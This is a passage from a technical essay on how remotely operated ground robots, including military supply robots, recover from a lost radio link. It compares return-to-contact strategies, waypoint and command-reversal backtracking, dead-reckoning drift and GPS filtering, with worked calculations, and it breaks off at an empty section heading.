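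The robot gives control back to the operator as soon as the link returns. ArduPilot instead keeps ground vehicles in the fallback mode until the operator selects another. ArduPilot's rule seems better for a ground robot in the field, because the operator may be looking elsewhere or still pushing the stick forward when the link comes back.

A vehicle that loses its link can **return to the last point of contact**. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the walking and flying robots that won the 2021 final under one human supervisor. Robots in the contest searched tunnels, caves and a mock-up of urban underground spaces. Each walking robot's software checked for a connection to the base station and, if it found none, sent the robot back along its own path until the connection returned.

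As an exception, the supervisor could give a robot a time budget for exploring out of range, and the robot came back into range when the time was up. It stored what it had found and transmitted it on reconnection. This makes the loss of contact planned rather than a fault, and it would suit a supply robot that has to pass a known dead spot. CERBERUS won on a tiebreak with 23 of a possible 40 points, but the points were for locating objects, so the win is little evidence of how well backtracking worked.

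*UGV-CBRN* (Schwaiger, Muster and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, built with the support of the Austrian Armed Forces, that **returns to its starting point** when it loses the connection to its operator. A routine called "Return" sends it to the place where it began mapping, which the software treats as the operator's location. This goal outranks the robot's own exploration goals and any goal the operator has set on the map, and only direct driving commands override it. The design makes sense in a contaminated building, where fetching a stranded robot would expose people to the danger it was meant to spare them.

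A rally point is an alternative destination that the crew picks before the mission. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a study of software certification, uses rally points in a safety module for a surveillance drone and suggests choosing places within line of sight of the ground station. The starting point may not be in line of sight, because it is just where the van stopped.

**Shutting down** is mainly for vehicles that could hurt someone. After a loss of manual control, PX4 can stop the motors immediately or switch off all its controllers. An armed ground robot might reasonably disable its weapon in the same way. For a supply robot, a full shutdown saves the battery but also turns off the receiver, so the link cannot come back.

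### Searching for a signal

Caccamo, Parasuraman and colleagues (2017), in *RCAMP*, tried to do better than backtracking. Their robot measures signal strength as it drives. After about five metres it has enough measurements for a statistical model that predicts the signal elsewhere and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A path planner then gives each step of a possible route a cost:

cost = (length of the step + estimated distance to the goal) × terrain factor × signal factor

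Both factors have a minimum value of 1. The terrain factor rises on rough ground and near obstacles, and the signal factor rises where the model predicts poor reception. If the robot loses contact and has no other goal, the planner routes it to the start, or to the transmitter if its position is known. The robot therefore searches for a signal by returning to the start along a route that favours good reception, and it can stop as soon as the link is restored.

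The researchers tested the planner in three simulated rescue scenes:

- The shortest route led out of radio coverage. An ordinary planner took it and lost the link, while RCAMP went round.
- One of two transmitters failed during the drive. RCAMP changed its route to stay within range of the other, and the ordinary planner lost contact again.
- An operator drove the robot out of coverage. RCAMP took it back to a place with reception and then on to its goal.

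Caccamo and colleagues reported no success rates and left tests on real vehicles for later, so their work shows only that the method can work. Far from any measurement, the model predicts the same constant signal everywhere, so it cannot predict the radio shadow of trees that the robot has not yet driven behind. Its predictions are most reliable along the route already driven, so a cautious search will often follow the same track as a plain return.

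People can also restore a lost link by moving the radio equipment instead of the robot. When the team helped Italian firefighters after the Amatrice earthquake, people regularly had to move the radio access points so that the robot could reconnect.

### When driving back failed

In *When Good Comms Go Bad* (2004), Ulam and Arkin simulated teams of robots crossing two military training villages, at Quantico and Fort Benning, from west to east. In the control runs, robots that lost contact with each other did not try to restore it. In the other runs, they used one of four behaviours, including retrotraverse, which means driving back along a recorded route. Ulam and Arkin ran twenty missions in each village for each combination of behaviours.

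These are the results for teams of two:

| Reaction to the loss | Robots that reached their goal | Time steps until the link was back |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at recovery | 95% | 140 |
| Both drove to the other's last known position | 98% | 69 |
| Both retraced their routes | 34% | 80 |
| One retraced its route, the other drove to its partner | 93% | 82 |
| One retraced its route, the other stopped | 13% | 89 |
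| Both made for open space | 25% | 362 |
| Both made for higher ground | 46% | 474 |

When the two robots lost contact with each other, retracing their paths restored it quickly but ruined the mission, usually because they had passed a building on opposite sides. They backed up until contact returned, resumed the mission and lost contact again behind the same building. Driving towards each other worked because it put both robots on the same side of the building.

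Retracing lowered the success rate more with four robots. When the whole team retraced its routes after any break in the link, none of the robots reached their goals, compared with 79% in the control runs. When only the cut-off robot retraced its route, 32% reached their goals.

This result can't be generalised to all automatic return. The robots failed because they resumed an unchanged plan, whereas the driver of a supply robot who gets the picture back at the bend can choose a different way round the trees. Both ends of the link were also moving, while a supply robot's station usually stays put. The robots that made no attempt at recovery were all heading for the same side of the village, so carrying on tended to bring them back into contact, whereas a supply robot that carries on usually gets further from its station. The experiment does show that speed of reconnection is a poor measure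 of a fallback. Ulam and Arkin also tried the behaviours, apart from the climb to higher ground, on real robots and described the first results as consistent, but gave no figures.

### Four premises

The case for returning to the last point of contact depends on four premises:

1. The vehicle's position caused the loss.
2. The way back is still passable.
3. The vehicle can find it.
4. Being there is better than staying or going on.

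The supply run, with the vehicle stopped 20 m past the bend, can serve as a test case. The link could have been lost because of the trees, a jammer covering a wide area, a satellite outage (if the vehicle had used Starlink instead of the mesh radio), or a strike on the cellar where the crew sat.

Only the trees clearly satisfy the first premise, that the vehicle lost the link because of its position. A jammer satisfies it only if the vehicle drove into an area that was already jammed. The vehicle's position is irrelevant if the cellar has been destroyed or if a satellite network fails. On 24 July 2025, a software failure took Starlink down for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front, and no robot could have regained its Starlink connection by driving elsewhere.

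Even when the loss depends on position, the vehicle may need to drive back farther. In the radio model that Caccamo and colleagues used, the signal weakens by 30 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If the supply robot had simply run out of range at 3 km, reversing 20 m would strengthen the signal by less than 0.1 decibels, and the link would be intermittent at best. To double the received power, a gain of 3 decibels, the robot would have to drive back about 600 m. A designer should therefore have the vehicle continue past the last point of contact until the signal is somewhat stronger than the link needs.

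**Passable and findable.** Whether these two premises hold depends mostly on how far the vehicle has to go. It crossed the last 20 m seconds ago and can reverse over them by counting the turns of its wheels. It can do this whichever of the four causes broke the link, but reversing 20 m helps only when the cause is trees. In the other three cases, the useful destinations may be kilometres away, and a new crater, a mine or a second robot on the same track could block the way. The vehicle should still be able to find its way after a strike on the cellar or during a Starlink outage, because neither affects GPS. A jammer may disrupt satellite positioning as well as the link, so the third premise is weakest under jamming, when the vehicle may also have to travel far.

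If trees are blocking the signal, going back to the bend gives the driver a picture and a choice of routes. But the bend lies at the edge of open fields, and the vehicle may be better hidden from drones among the trees. Under wide-area jamming or in a satellite outage, going back would expose the vehicle without restoring the link, so it should stay where it is. After a strike on the cellar, nobody will answer when the vehicle reaches the bend. Returning to the start is hardly better, since enemy drones may still be watching the area and could follow the vehicle to the van and the rest of the crew.

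The right fallback also depends on the direction of travel. When a robot is carrying a casualty to the rear, its last point of contact is behind it, towards the enemy, so continuing both serves the mission and leads to safety. A single fixed setting would be wrong for either the outbound or the return leg, so the crew should be able to set a different fallback for each.

The same argument applies to navigation. If the drone designed by Shankar and colleagues loses GPS and does not regain it within a few seconds, it flies back to the last waypoint where it had a fix. They prefer this to a rally point because nobody knows whether GPS works there. This reasoning is sound if an obstacle blocked the signal, but it again fails if a jammer was switched on after the drone passed the waypoint.

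### Trying several in order

No single fallback suits every cause:

| Cause | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|
| Obstacle between the antennas | Last point of contact, then a different route |
| Too great a distance | Back past the last point of contact until the signal has a margin |
| Vehicle drove into a jammed area | Last point of contact or further |
| Jammer came on around the vehicle | Wait under cover, then a rally point outside the area |
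| Satellite outage | Wait, then drive into range of another radio or to a rally point |
| Operator's station destroyed | A rally point where a second crew can take over |
| Vehicle's own radio damaged | A place where people can reach it |

A vehicle can sometimes narrow down why the link was lost. A signal that fades over hundreds of metres suggests distance, while one that vanishes within a metre suggests an obstacle, a jammer or damage. Strong radio noise on the channel points to jamming. If the supply robot still received messages from the relay on the mast but none from the cellar, the fault would lie beyond the relay, and reversing to the bend would not restore the link. All these clues can mislead, and the standard autopilot settings described here use none of them.

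The alternative is to use the fallbacks themselves as tests, with the cheapest first. For the supply robot the sequence might be:

1. Stop half a second after the last steering command.
2. Wait 30 seconds with the receiver on.
3. Reverse to the last point of contact and face the way the vehicle faced when the link worked.
4. If there is still no contact, go back behind the trees and wait.
5. Drive to a rally point while the battery still allows it.
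6. Park there and keep the receiver on.

If the vehicle again stopped 20 m past the bend, reversing that distance at 6 km/h would take 12 seconds. If the trees had caused the loss, the driver would have the picture back about 45 seconds after it. If the cause was something else, the manoeuvre would add less than half a minute in the open and rule out the simplest explanation.

The remaining battery charge determines the deadline for step 5. PX4 has a function for aircraft that starts the return when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get back plus a safety margin. Under the same rule, the supply robot would need 30 minutes to drive to a rally point 3 km away, or 45 minutes with a 50% margin. With enough charge for 90 minutes of driving, it could wait up to 45 minutes before setting off, or somewhat less if its receiver and computer draw much power.

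Shankar and colleagues specified a much faster sequence. After three seconds without a heartbeat, their drone flies to a rally point and tries to reconnect for five seconds. If it can't, it returns to the launch point. If it reconnects, it resumes its mission, but on the third such loss it abandons the mission and returns to the launch point. These short waits are reasonable for an aircraft that uses up its battery by hovering, but a ground robot can wait far longer.

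Counting link losses is a good idea for any vehicle that resumes its mission by itself, because a limit on them would have stopped the endless back-and-forth in Ulam and Arkin's simulation. But the limit has to suit the terrain. If each interruption on the casualty run lasted more than three seconds, a limit of three losses would have ended the mission after about 15 m of the 1.7 km.

Ulam and Arkin also tested a sequence of behaviours on teams of four robots. Their program chose a behaviour to suit the surroundings, recorded which ones had failed, and switched to another when a time limit ran out. Completion rates rose slightly above those of the control runs, and the best result came when only the cut-off robot reacted. This was a large improvement on retracing alone, but much of the gain came from avoiding the drop in completion rates that retracing had caused.

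## Retracing a recorded route

To get back to the bend, the supply robot needs a record of how it got past it. The record can list the driver's commands, the robot's positions, or its positions with speeds and turning places.

| Method | What the vehicle records | What it needs for the return |
|---|---|---|
| Command reversal | The operator's last commands | A radio with a small memory |
| Waypoint backtracking | Positions and times | An estimate of its position |
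| The US Army's retrotraverse of the 1990s | Positions, speeds and turning places | An accurate position, and computer control of steering, throttle, brake and gears |

In *Autonomous Land Navigation*, a 1989 paper from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, Klarer describes a Jeep Cherokee that could drive itself back along its recorded route. The purpose was to bring a vehicle home after a confirmed communications failure, so that nobody had to fetch it. *Lunar Rover Cargo Transport* (2026), an account of a field test, still lists backtracking to a place with a reliable link as a future extension. The rover in that test could already repeat recorded routes, and signal dropouts did not disturb the longer runs because those runs needed no operator. A vehicle that can retrace a route therefore still needs a trigger to make it do so when it loses contact.

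### Undoing the commands

The simplest method does not require the robot to know its position. The U.S. Navy's *Method for automatic recovery of lost communications for unmanned ground robots*, patent 9,246,749, builds it into the robot's radio. The radio stores the last few seconds of commands, and each new command replaces the oldest. If the link breaks, the radio first waits (the patent suggests 10 seconds), because rough ground can shake the antenna and briefly interrupt the signal. If the link is still down, the radio sends the robot the opposite of the last command, as if the operator had sent it, and deletes that command from its memory. It repeats this with each earlier command until the link returns or the memory is empty.

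The patent includes an example with five commands:

| Driven | Command | Opposite | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Forward for 10 s at half speed | Backward for 10 s at half speed | 5th |
| 2nd | Turn right by 90°, going forward | Turn left by 90°, going backward | 4th |
| 3rd | Forward for 3 s at half speed | Backward for 3 s at half speed | 3rd |
| 4th | Turn right by 45°, going forward | Turn left by 45°, going backward | 2nd |
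| 5th | Forward for 4 s at half speed | Backward for 4 s at half speed | 1st |

The robot loses the link as it goes round an obstacle. It backs up for four seconds, undoes the 45-degree turn, and regains the link partway through the three-second reverse, so it never gets to the 90-degree turn. If half speed is 1 m/s, the robot has backed up between 4 and 7 m, not counting the turn.

"Left" in the third column has to mean the direction in which the robot's nose swings. To retrace a right turn in reverse, a wheeled vehicle keeps its steering wheel turned to the right and changes only the gear. Reversing the steering angle as well would send the vehicle onto a different curve.

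Command reversal works without GPS, cameras, gyroscopes or maps, and because it runs in the radio, a unit could fit it to different robots without changing their software. It can also restore a link that was lost for reasons unrelated to the robot's location. Some tracked robots, for example, can raise themselves on flippers, which are short tracked arms. This tilts the antenna, which may then radiate in the wrong direction. Reversing the last command, "raise the flippers", lowers the robot and restores the link. A method that only records positions could not do this, because the robot's position has not changed.

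The memory limits how far the robot can go back. The supply robot needs 12 seconds for the 20 m back to the bend, so a ten-second memory would leave it more than 3 m short. If the vehicle follows its last command until a timeout expires, it also covers ground while the radio receives no new commands. The radio would have to count the seconds before the timeout too, or the return would stop short by the distance covered in that time.

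The deeper problem is that the robot may not move as commanded. *DRIVE Through the Unpredictability* (2025) describes slip as the terrain-dependent difference between a ground robot's commanded and actual motion. If the tracks spin in mud for five seconds without moving the robot, the radio would still reverse it for five seconds on the way back. Much of the error would cancel if slip were the same in both directions, but the robot may climb a slope on the way out and descend it on the way back, or churn up soft ground on the first pass and sink on the second.

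Turns are harder to retrace than straight lines. Tracked robots usually skid-steer, turning by running one track faster than the other, which makes both tracks scrape sideways over the ground. Hogg, Rankin and colleagues (2001), in *Sensors and Algorithms for Small Robot Leader/Follower Behavior*, worked with a tracked robot of about 20 kg and considered motor measurements untrustworthy during such turns, especially for rotation. The commanded track movement is therefore unlikely to be a better guide to the robot's rotation than the measured movement.

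Suppose the robot should undo a 45-degree turn but only manages 40 degrees because the grass is wet. It then backs up in a straight line with a heading error of 5 degrees:

sideways error = distance × sin(heading error)

Over 20 m, this is 20 × 0.087, or about 1.7 m.

| Heading error | After 5 m | After 20 m | After 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.2 m | 0.7 m | 3.5 m |
| 5° | 0.4 m | 1.7 m | 8.7 m |
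| 10° | 0.9 m | 3.5 m | 17.4 m |

An error of 1.7 m probably does not matter for reception in an open field, but it matters a great deal in a cleared lane through a minefield or on a plank bridge, and the radio cannot detect it. Undoing commands is also useless if the robot has rolled over. The U.S. Navy suggests adding a gyroscope to detect this, so that the robot rights itself before it backs up. Command reversal seems to be a good, cheap remedy for the last few metres but a bad one for longer distances.

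### Backtracking along waypoints

A robot that records its positions rather than its commands can correct its errors along the way. Phillips, Rudakevych and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomous behaviors for a remote vehicle*, describe this method in a patent application for iRobot, an American robot manufacturer, which continues a 2007 application. Galitzine (2012), in *iRobot Secures 100th Patent*, reports that the company's hundredth US patent protects this kind of return. According to the report, iRobot offered it on the 510 PackBot, a small tracked robot, with an add-on called the User Assist Package. The report repeats a company news release, so it is evidence that the product existed but not that it worked well.

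On the way out, the robot builds a list of waypoints:

1. While it is moving, it waits until a set time has passed.
2. It works out its position and the distance from the last waypoint.
3. If that distance is below a minimum, it goes back to step 1.
4. Otherwise it stores its position and the time.

The minimum distance keeps the list short when a robot shuffles about on one spot, for example while its operator works with the gripper.

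The return starts when no control signal has arrived for a set time, or when the operator orders it:

1. The robot adds its present position and time to the list.
2. It notes the time at which the return starts.
3. It leaves out the waypoints that it recorded during earlier returns.
4. It joins the remaining ones into a path, newest first.
5. It drives towards the next waypoint for one cycle of its control program, checks for a signal, and repeats this until it receives one.
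6. It notes the time at which the return ended and hands control back to the operator.

Phillips and colleagues also allow the robot to start back when the link is merely bad, judging by signal strength or by the share of data packets lost from any stream, including video. This would cover the case where heartbeats still arrive but the operator's picture has frozen. The rule for ending the return is less well designed. In the first claim of one of the granted patents, the robot drives from waypoint to waypoint until it receives a control signal, so a single message at the edge of coverage could end the return where the link is barely usable.

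The times in the next example come from the application, and the speed of 1 m/s is an assumption to make the distances easy to follow. A robot drives back and forth along a straight line:

| Time | What the robot does | Waypoints recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 s | Drives out to 8 m | At 3 m (3 s) and 7 m (7 s) |
| 8–12 s | Loses the link and returns to 4 m | At 7 m (9 s) and 5 m (11 s) |
| 12–18 s | Drives out again to 10 m | At 9 m (17 s) |
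| 18 s | Loses the link again | |

If the robot followed the whole list backwards, it would reverse from 10 m to 5 m, drive forward to 7 m, and then reverse to the start. It would drive 14 m to cover 10 m, and every further link loss would add another back-and-forth movement. Because the robot recorded that its first return ran from about the 8-second mark to the 12-second mark, it drops the two waypoints from that interval and reverses in a straight line.

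The example keeps the waypoint at 7 m from the first trip out, although the robot has since driven back past it. This is harmless on a straight line but can cause a needless detour at a fork. Suppose the robot loses the link behind the left side of a house, returns to the fork, and the driver then tries the right side. If the old waypoint is still on the list, the next return would take the robot back to the fork and then behind the left side of the house again. Phillips and colleagues include a step that erases waypoints the robot has already used, which prevents this. The robot should also store a waypoint at the fork, because the straight line between the remaining waypoints might otherwise go through the house.

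A loop that the operator drove by hand, unrelated to an earlier return, stays in iRobot's list. The return described in ArduPilot's *Smart RTL Mode* removes such loops. Where the recorded path comes within a set distance of itself, the software cuts out the section between those two points, so a robot that circled a barn to inspect it would not circle it again on the way home. The software also replaces curves with straight lines that stay within the same distance of the original path.

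Removing loops can send the robot across ground it has not driven. If the set distance is 2 m and the robot has driven along both sides of a ditch 1 m wide, the software may treat the two tracks as meeting and send the robot straight across. Crews on broken ground should therefore set the distance low, but then the software simplifies less and stores more points. ArduPilot can store at most 500. When the memory is full, the vehicle can no longer use this kind of return. It notifies the operator's station, but the message cannot arrive if the link is already down. For a 5 km route, 500 points means an average of one every 10 m, which is plenty for a straight farm track but tight for a winding path through ruins. Klarer's Jeep, with a 1980s computer, could store over 150 km of routes at one point every 2 m, or some 75,000 points.

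When the memory is full, deleting the oldest points would be a better rule, at least for a robot that only needs to regain its link. The robot would lose the route home but keep the route to the last point of contact.

To follow the list of waypoints, iRobot's robot steers towards a moving target on the path about 1 m ahead. This rounds off the corners, where the robot would jerk if it drove exactly to each waypoint before turning to the next. If cutting a corner would take the robot too far from a waypoint, the software brings the target closer. Phillips and colleagues let the robot drive forwards, backwards, or whichever way needs less turning. Driving backwards is usually quickest for a robot that has just stopped behind a row of trees.

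### The Army's truck at Fort Hood

In 1994 and 1995 the US Army used a robotic HMMWV, its standard light truck, as a scout among hundreds of crewed vehicles in brigade exercises at Fort Hood, Texas. *GPS Aided Retrotraverse For Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, by Murphy and Legowik of NIST (1996), gives the fullest account of how the truck drove itself back.

A soldier first drove the truck from a secondary observation point to the main one, set up its sensors and got out. On the way, the navigation system recorded the truck's position and speed every metre, and the soldier marked clear places where the truck could turn round. A remote operator then watched for targets through the truck's sensors and could later order it to drive back to the secondary point. This order needed a working link, and link loss did not trigger the return. The same driving method would also work with an automatic trigger,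 which is what Klarer had in mind for the Jeep.

After the order, the truck does the following:

1. It starts its engine, shifts to reverse and backs up along its path.
2. At the first turning place, it steers into the clear area until it has turned by 120 degrees.
3. It stops, shifts into forward gear and steers back onto the path.
4. It follows the path at the recorded speeds.
5. At the last turning place, it turns again so that it backs into its final position.

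Replaying the recorded speeds is a simple way to reuse the soldier's judgement. If he slowed down for a washed-out stretch, the truck slows down there too. Klarer's Jeep calculated its speed from the bends instead of using the driver's, and limited sideways acceleration to 0.098 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity. On bends, it could therefore reach its top speed of 7 km/h only if the radius was at least 39 m. This rule makes cornering very gentle but does not account for potholes.

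### Pure pursuit

The truck steers by a method called pure pursuit. The computer picks a goal point on the path a fixed distance ahead, calculates the circular arc from the truck to that point, and sets the steering to follow it. A moment later it repeats this with a new goal point, so the truck never completes an arc.

The formula follows from the geometry of a circle. Let *x* be the distance to the goal point straight ahead and *y* its distance to the side. The arc starts in the direction the truck is facing, so the centre of the circle lies directly to the side of the truck, at a distance *r*. The goal point is also on the circle, which gives

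x² + (y − r)² = r²

and therefore

r = (x² + y²) ÷ 2y.

Since x² + y² is the square of the look-ahead distance *d*, r = d² ÷ 2y. With a look-ahead of 6 m and a goal point half a metre to the left, the truck steers left along an arc with a radius of 36 m. With a look-ahead of 12 m, the radius is 144 m, so the turn is a quarter as sharp.

The look-ahead therefore has to suit the speed. The truck cuts tight corners if it is too long, and makes sharp corrections, overshoots and becomes unstable at higher speeds if it is too short. Murphy and Legowik set the look-ahead to 6 m when the truck drove at 30 km/h or less, and doubled it for faster driving, up to a limit of 80 km/h.

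The truck typically stayed within 0.1 m of the path, measured sideways. Klarer's Jeep, which used a different steering rule, was off by an average of 0.48 m on routes of up to 1.6 km. These figures probably measure how closely each vehicle followed its stored path, judged by its own calculated position, so they would not include errors in that position. If the calculated position is off by 3 m, the truck can be 3 m from the road while appearing to follow the path to within 0.1 m.

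The Jeep also could not detect obstacles, so its route had to be clear. Murphy and Legowik did not expect a battlefield to stay clear, and were adding a laser scanner with a range of 50 m that produced one image per second. At 30 km/h, the truck covers about 8 m between images. If the software could not plan a way round an obstacle, it would alert the operator, who would drive the truck past by remote control. This would not work if the truck was returning because it had lost the radio link.

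### Joining dead reckoning to GPS

Retracing a route depends on the vehicle's estimate of its position, which the HMMWV got from dead reckoning and differential GPS. Dead reckoning used an odometer on the rear axle and an Army navigation unit with three laser gyroscopes and three accelerometers. It gave a position 25 times a second, but its error grew with distance, mainly because the wheels slipped. In differential GPS, a fixed receiver at a known place measures the errors in its own satellite position and sends corrections to the vehicle. Its error did not grow with distance, but the system was noisy, gave a position only once a second and sometimes failed under trees or near buildings.

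A Kalman filter combines the two. It is a procedure for updating an estimate whenever a new, imperfect measurement arrives, with more weight on whichever of the two is less uncertain. In Murphy and Legowik's version, it estimates the drift of the dead reckoning and not the position itself. Each GPS reading gives a measured drift:

z = dead-reckoned position − GPS position

The filter keeps an estimated drift *d* and the uncertainty of that estimate, *p*. It also has two constants of a sort. The GPS noise, *r*, stays the same. The drift that the vehicle may have added since the last reading, *q*, is proportional to the distance it has travelled in the meantime. At every reading, the filter calculates

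K = p ÷ (p + r)

new d = d + K × (z − d)

new p = p × (1 − K) + q.

The vehicle's position is then the dead-reckoned position minus *d*. The filter does this separately for north and east.

For example, suppose GPS is accurate to about 1 m, so r = 1, and p = 0.25. Then K = 0.2, so the filter moves its estimate one fifth of the way towards each new measurement. If the estimated drift was 2 m and GPS now indicates 3 m, the new estimate is 2.2 m. If the vehicle covers 2 m between readings and this adds q = 0.05, the new p is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the next reading gets the same weight.

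Now the truck slides 1 m sideways on a patch of snow. The filter at first treats 80% of the slide as GPS noise. The remaining error is 0.33 m after five readings and 0.11 m after ten. In Murphy and Legowik's tests, the filter likewise needed a few seconds to correct the error after the truck slipped on snow.

If GPS fails for 200 m, the vehicle continues on dead reckoning with the last estimate of the drift. By the time GPS returns, *q* has grown to 5 and K to 0.84, so the filter moves most of the way to the first new reading. This is sensible if the reading is good, but it may not be, since satellites coming into view are one of the main causes of sudden jumps. *Accurate waypoint navigation using non-differential GPS* (Bruch, Gilbreath and colleagues, 2002) describes a filter built for a small Navy robot that guards against this. When the GPS position jumps by more than 2 m, the software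 temporarily raises the assumed GPS noise, then lowers it again if GPS stays at the new position.

### How fast dead reckoning drifts

Murphy and Legowik measured a drift of slightly more than 0.1% of the distance travelled on pavement and dry grass. When they drove the truck round a square course with patches of snow, the drift rose to 0.4%. Other vehicles did better or much worse:

| Vehicle | Ground | Error as a share of distance |
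|---|---|---|
| HMMWV | Pavement, dry grass | Slightly over 0.1% |
| HMMWV | Course with patches of snow | 0.4% |
| Road car | Roads, in all weathers | 0.2% on average |
| Small tracked robot | Loop round a metal shed | About 4% |

The figure for the road car comes from *Do We Still Need to Work on Odometry for Autonomous Driving?* (Le Gentil, Lisus and Barfoot, 2025). Its method uses only a wheel sensor and a gyroscope, and it beat the best radar methods on a public set of test drives. Errors on individual drives ranged from 0.11% to 0.37%, with the higher ones mostly on roads with deep snow. The reference positions partly relied on the same wheel sensor, which may make the average error look slightly lower than it is. The method was clearly less accurate when the researchers drove in a snowstorm and pulled the handbrake in sharp turns.

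The last row is the most relevant to Ukraine's ground robots. Bruch and colleagues switched off GPS partway through a run, and after almost 120 m the robot's estimated position was off by about 5 m. This was a single run with equipment from 2002, and today's small sensors are better, but most of the error came from heading, which is still hard to measure on a tracked robot. The laser gyroscopes in the Army truck would solve the problem but cost too much for a $10,000 robot.

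A compass is of limited help because the metal in a robot can disturb its reading. When Hogg and colleagues turned their robot's tracks by hand, the compass reading swung by over 130 degrees because the tracks contained metal belts. They switched to nylon belts where possible. Bruch and colleagues found it better to turn the compass off whenever GPS failed, partly because of the shed.

Dead reckoning is still useful despite more elaborate navigation methods. For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) collected 64 km of data with a robot in a subarctic forest through all the seasons. Complex mapping methods were only slightly more accurate than a baseline based on the robot's measurements of its own motion, and failed more easily.

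### Why a short return is easier

Suppose the supply robot has driven 3 km and its dead reckoning drifts by 0.4%, so its estimated position may be 12 m out. When it backs up to the bend, only the drift since it recorded the bend matters. The position it recorded for the bend is out by nearly the same 12 m, so the two errors cancel.

If the robot went a distance *s* past a spot and then drove back to it, it has travelled 2*s* since it recorded that spot. The error relative to the recorded route is therefore about

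error = 2 × s × drift rate.

| Distance driven back | At 0.1% | At 0.4% | At 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 cm | 16 cm | 1.6 m |
| 500 m | 1 m | 4 m | 40 m |
| 5 km | 10 m | 40 m | 400 m |

The formula also gives the longest return for a given tolerance. If the robot must stay within 1 m of its old track, it can go back 500 m at a drift of 0.1%, 125 m at 0.4%, and 12.5 m at 4%. At that tolerance, a return of 20 m is easy for the Army's truck but slightly too far for the small tracked robot. A return of 5 km on dead reckoning alone would be risky for either.

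This rule of thumb can be wrong in either direction. Some errors cancel on the way back. If the software assumes that the wheels are 1% larger than they are, it overstates the distance by 1% both on the way out and on the way back, so the vehicle still stops at the right place. Wheel slip cancels only if it is the same both ways.

A drifting gyroscope has the opposite effect, because the heading error itself grows with time. If the heading drifts at a constant rate while the vehicle drives straight out and straight back, the sideways error is

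error = heading drift × s² ÷ speed,

with the drift in radians per unit of time. Phillips and colleagues give a limit of one degree per minute for the motion sensors that they added to a PackBot. At 6 km/h and at that limit, without help from a compass or GPS, the error is 7 cm after a return of 20 m but 44 m after one of 500 m. Going 25 times as far makes the error 625 times as large. The formula above, with its steady percentage, is therefore too optimistic about long returns for a vehicle with a cheap gyroscope.

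Driving faster reduces this error, since the gyroscope has less time to drift. Standing still before the return also reduces it, if the software uses the pause to correct the gyroscope. Le Gentil and colleagues' software measured the gyroscope's error whenever the wheels were not turning, because any nonzero reading from a stationary vehicle must be error. A robot that waits 30 seconds for its link to come back could correct its gyroscope during that time.

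GPS errors also cancel when the robot returns soon. According to Bruch and colleagues, part of the error in uncorrected GPS can reach 30 feet (9 m) or more, but it changes slowly, over hours. A robot that comes back to the bend within a minute measures almost the same wrong coordinates as before. After an afternoon, the coordinates may have shifted by several metres, enough to put the robot in the ditch beside the track. But this error does not grow with distance, so for a return of several kilometres even uncorrected GPS is far better than dead reckoning alone.

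## Finding the way back when satellite positioning is jammed

A vehicle that loses its radio link in war often also loses satellite positioning. A single obstacle can block both signals. In dev.ua's *Ukrainian startup Lanka Robotics is working on the autonomy of drones*, a co-founder names tree belts and tall buildings as places where ground robots lose both Starlink and GPS. Jamming GPS can also cut a Starlink link, since a terminal needs its own position before it can connect. An army trying to stop drones also has good reason to jam their control links and GPS in the same area.

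Spoofing, in which an enemy transmitter imitates the satellites, is worse than losing GPS. When GPS is lost, the receiver reports the loss and the vehicle can continue by dead reckoning, whose error grows gradually. A spoofed receiver reports a false position that looks normal, and the vehicle steers by it.

Suppose a vehicle drives at 2 m/s and uses the Army truck's filter, which moves one fifth of the way towards each new GPS reading. A spoofer shifts the apparent position sideways by 0.5 m every second, well below the 2 m jump that the small Navy robot's filter was built to catch. After a minute the false position is 30 m off, and the filter, which lags about 2 m behind it, is wrong by 28 m. With GPS switched off, even a small tracked robot with a drift of 4% would be only about 5 m out after the same 120 m. Software could detect that 28 m is more than dead reckoning would drift over 120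 m and reject the GPS readings. The vehicle would then have to rely on dead reckoning, which is good enough for 20 m but not for several kilometres.

Teach and repeat navigation works without satellites. The vehicle records sensor data along a route and later follows the route by matching new data to the record. If the radio link is lost, the vehicle returns using the record from its outward trip.

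### Recording and matching

Furgale and Barfoot (2010), in *Visual Teach and Repeat for Long-Range Rover Autonomy*, used a six-wheeled rover with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. On the teaching drive, the system works as follows:

1. The camera takes a pair of pictures, one through each lens.
2. Software picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a rock, and describes the appearance of each one in 64 numbers.
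3. It calculates how far away each point is from the shift between the two pictures.
4. It tracks the points from one pair to the next to estimate the vehicle's own movement, a form of dead reckoning called visual odometry.
5. It divides the route into small maps, or submaps, each covering 5 m of path and overlapping the next by half. A submap holds the points and the path that the vehicle took past them.

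The calculation in step 3 is

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses ÷ shift.

For this camera, with lenses 24 cm apart, the distance in metres is about 110 divided by the shift in pixels. A rock 10 m away shifts by 11 pixels, and an error of one pixel changes its estimated distance by about a metre. A hilltop 110 m away shifts by a single pixel, so the same error could put it at 55 m or at infinity. Distant points are therefore useful for estimating the vehicle's heading but much less useful for estimating its position. Most of the points the rover matched were near the horizon, so the system corrected heading better than position.

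To repeat the route, the vehicle does this:

1. It loads a submap and looks for the stored points in the current view. At least nine have to match.
2. From the matches, it calculates its position and heading relative to the submap, and so its offset from the taught path.
3. It steers to reduce the offset.
4. It uses visual odometry on every picture and matches against the submap on every third, because the computer was too slow to do both each time.
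5. Halfway along the submap's path, it loads the next submap.
6. If it has driven 50 m without a match, it stops, alerts the operator and searches the neighbouring submaps.

With a camera on a tripod, Furgale and Barfoot found that matching worked up to 1 m to either side of the path and with the camera turned by more than 20 degrees. The 1 m tolerance also limits how far the vehicle can drive between matches. A small robot whose dead reckoning drifts by 4% would be 1 m off after 25 m. The rover's visual odometry was more accurate, and the system recovered after as much as 40 m without a match.

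The record took up 348 megabytes per kilometre, so a 5 km supply route needs about 1.7 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The 2010 system had a serious drawback in an emergency because it logged pictures during the drive and built the submaps afterwards. A vehicle that had just lost its link would have had to process its route before it could start back. Later systems build the map during the drive.

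### Why the map can be wrong

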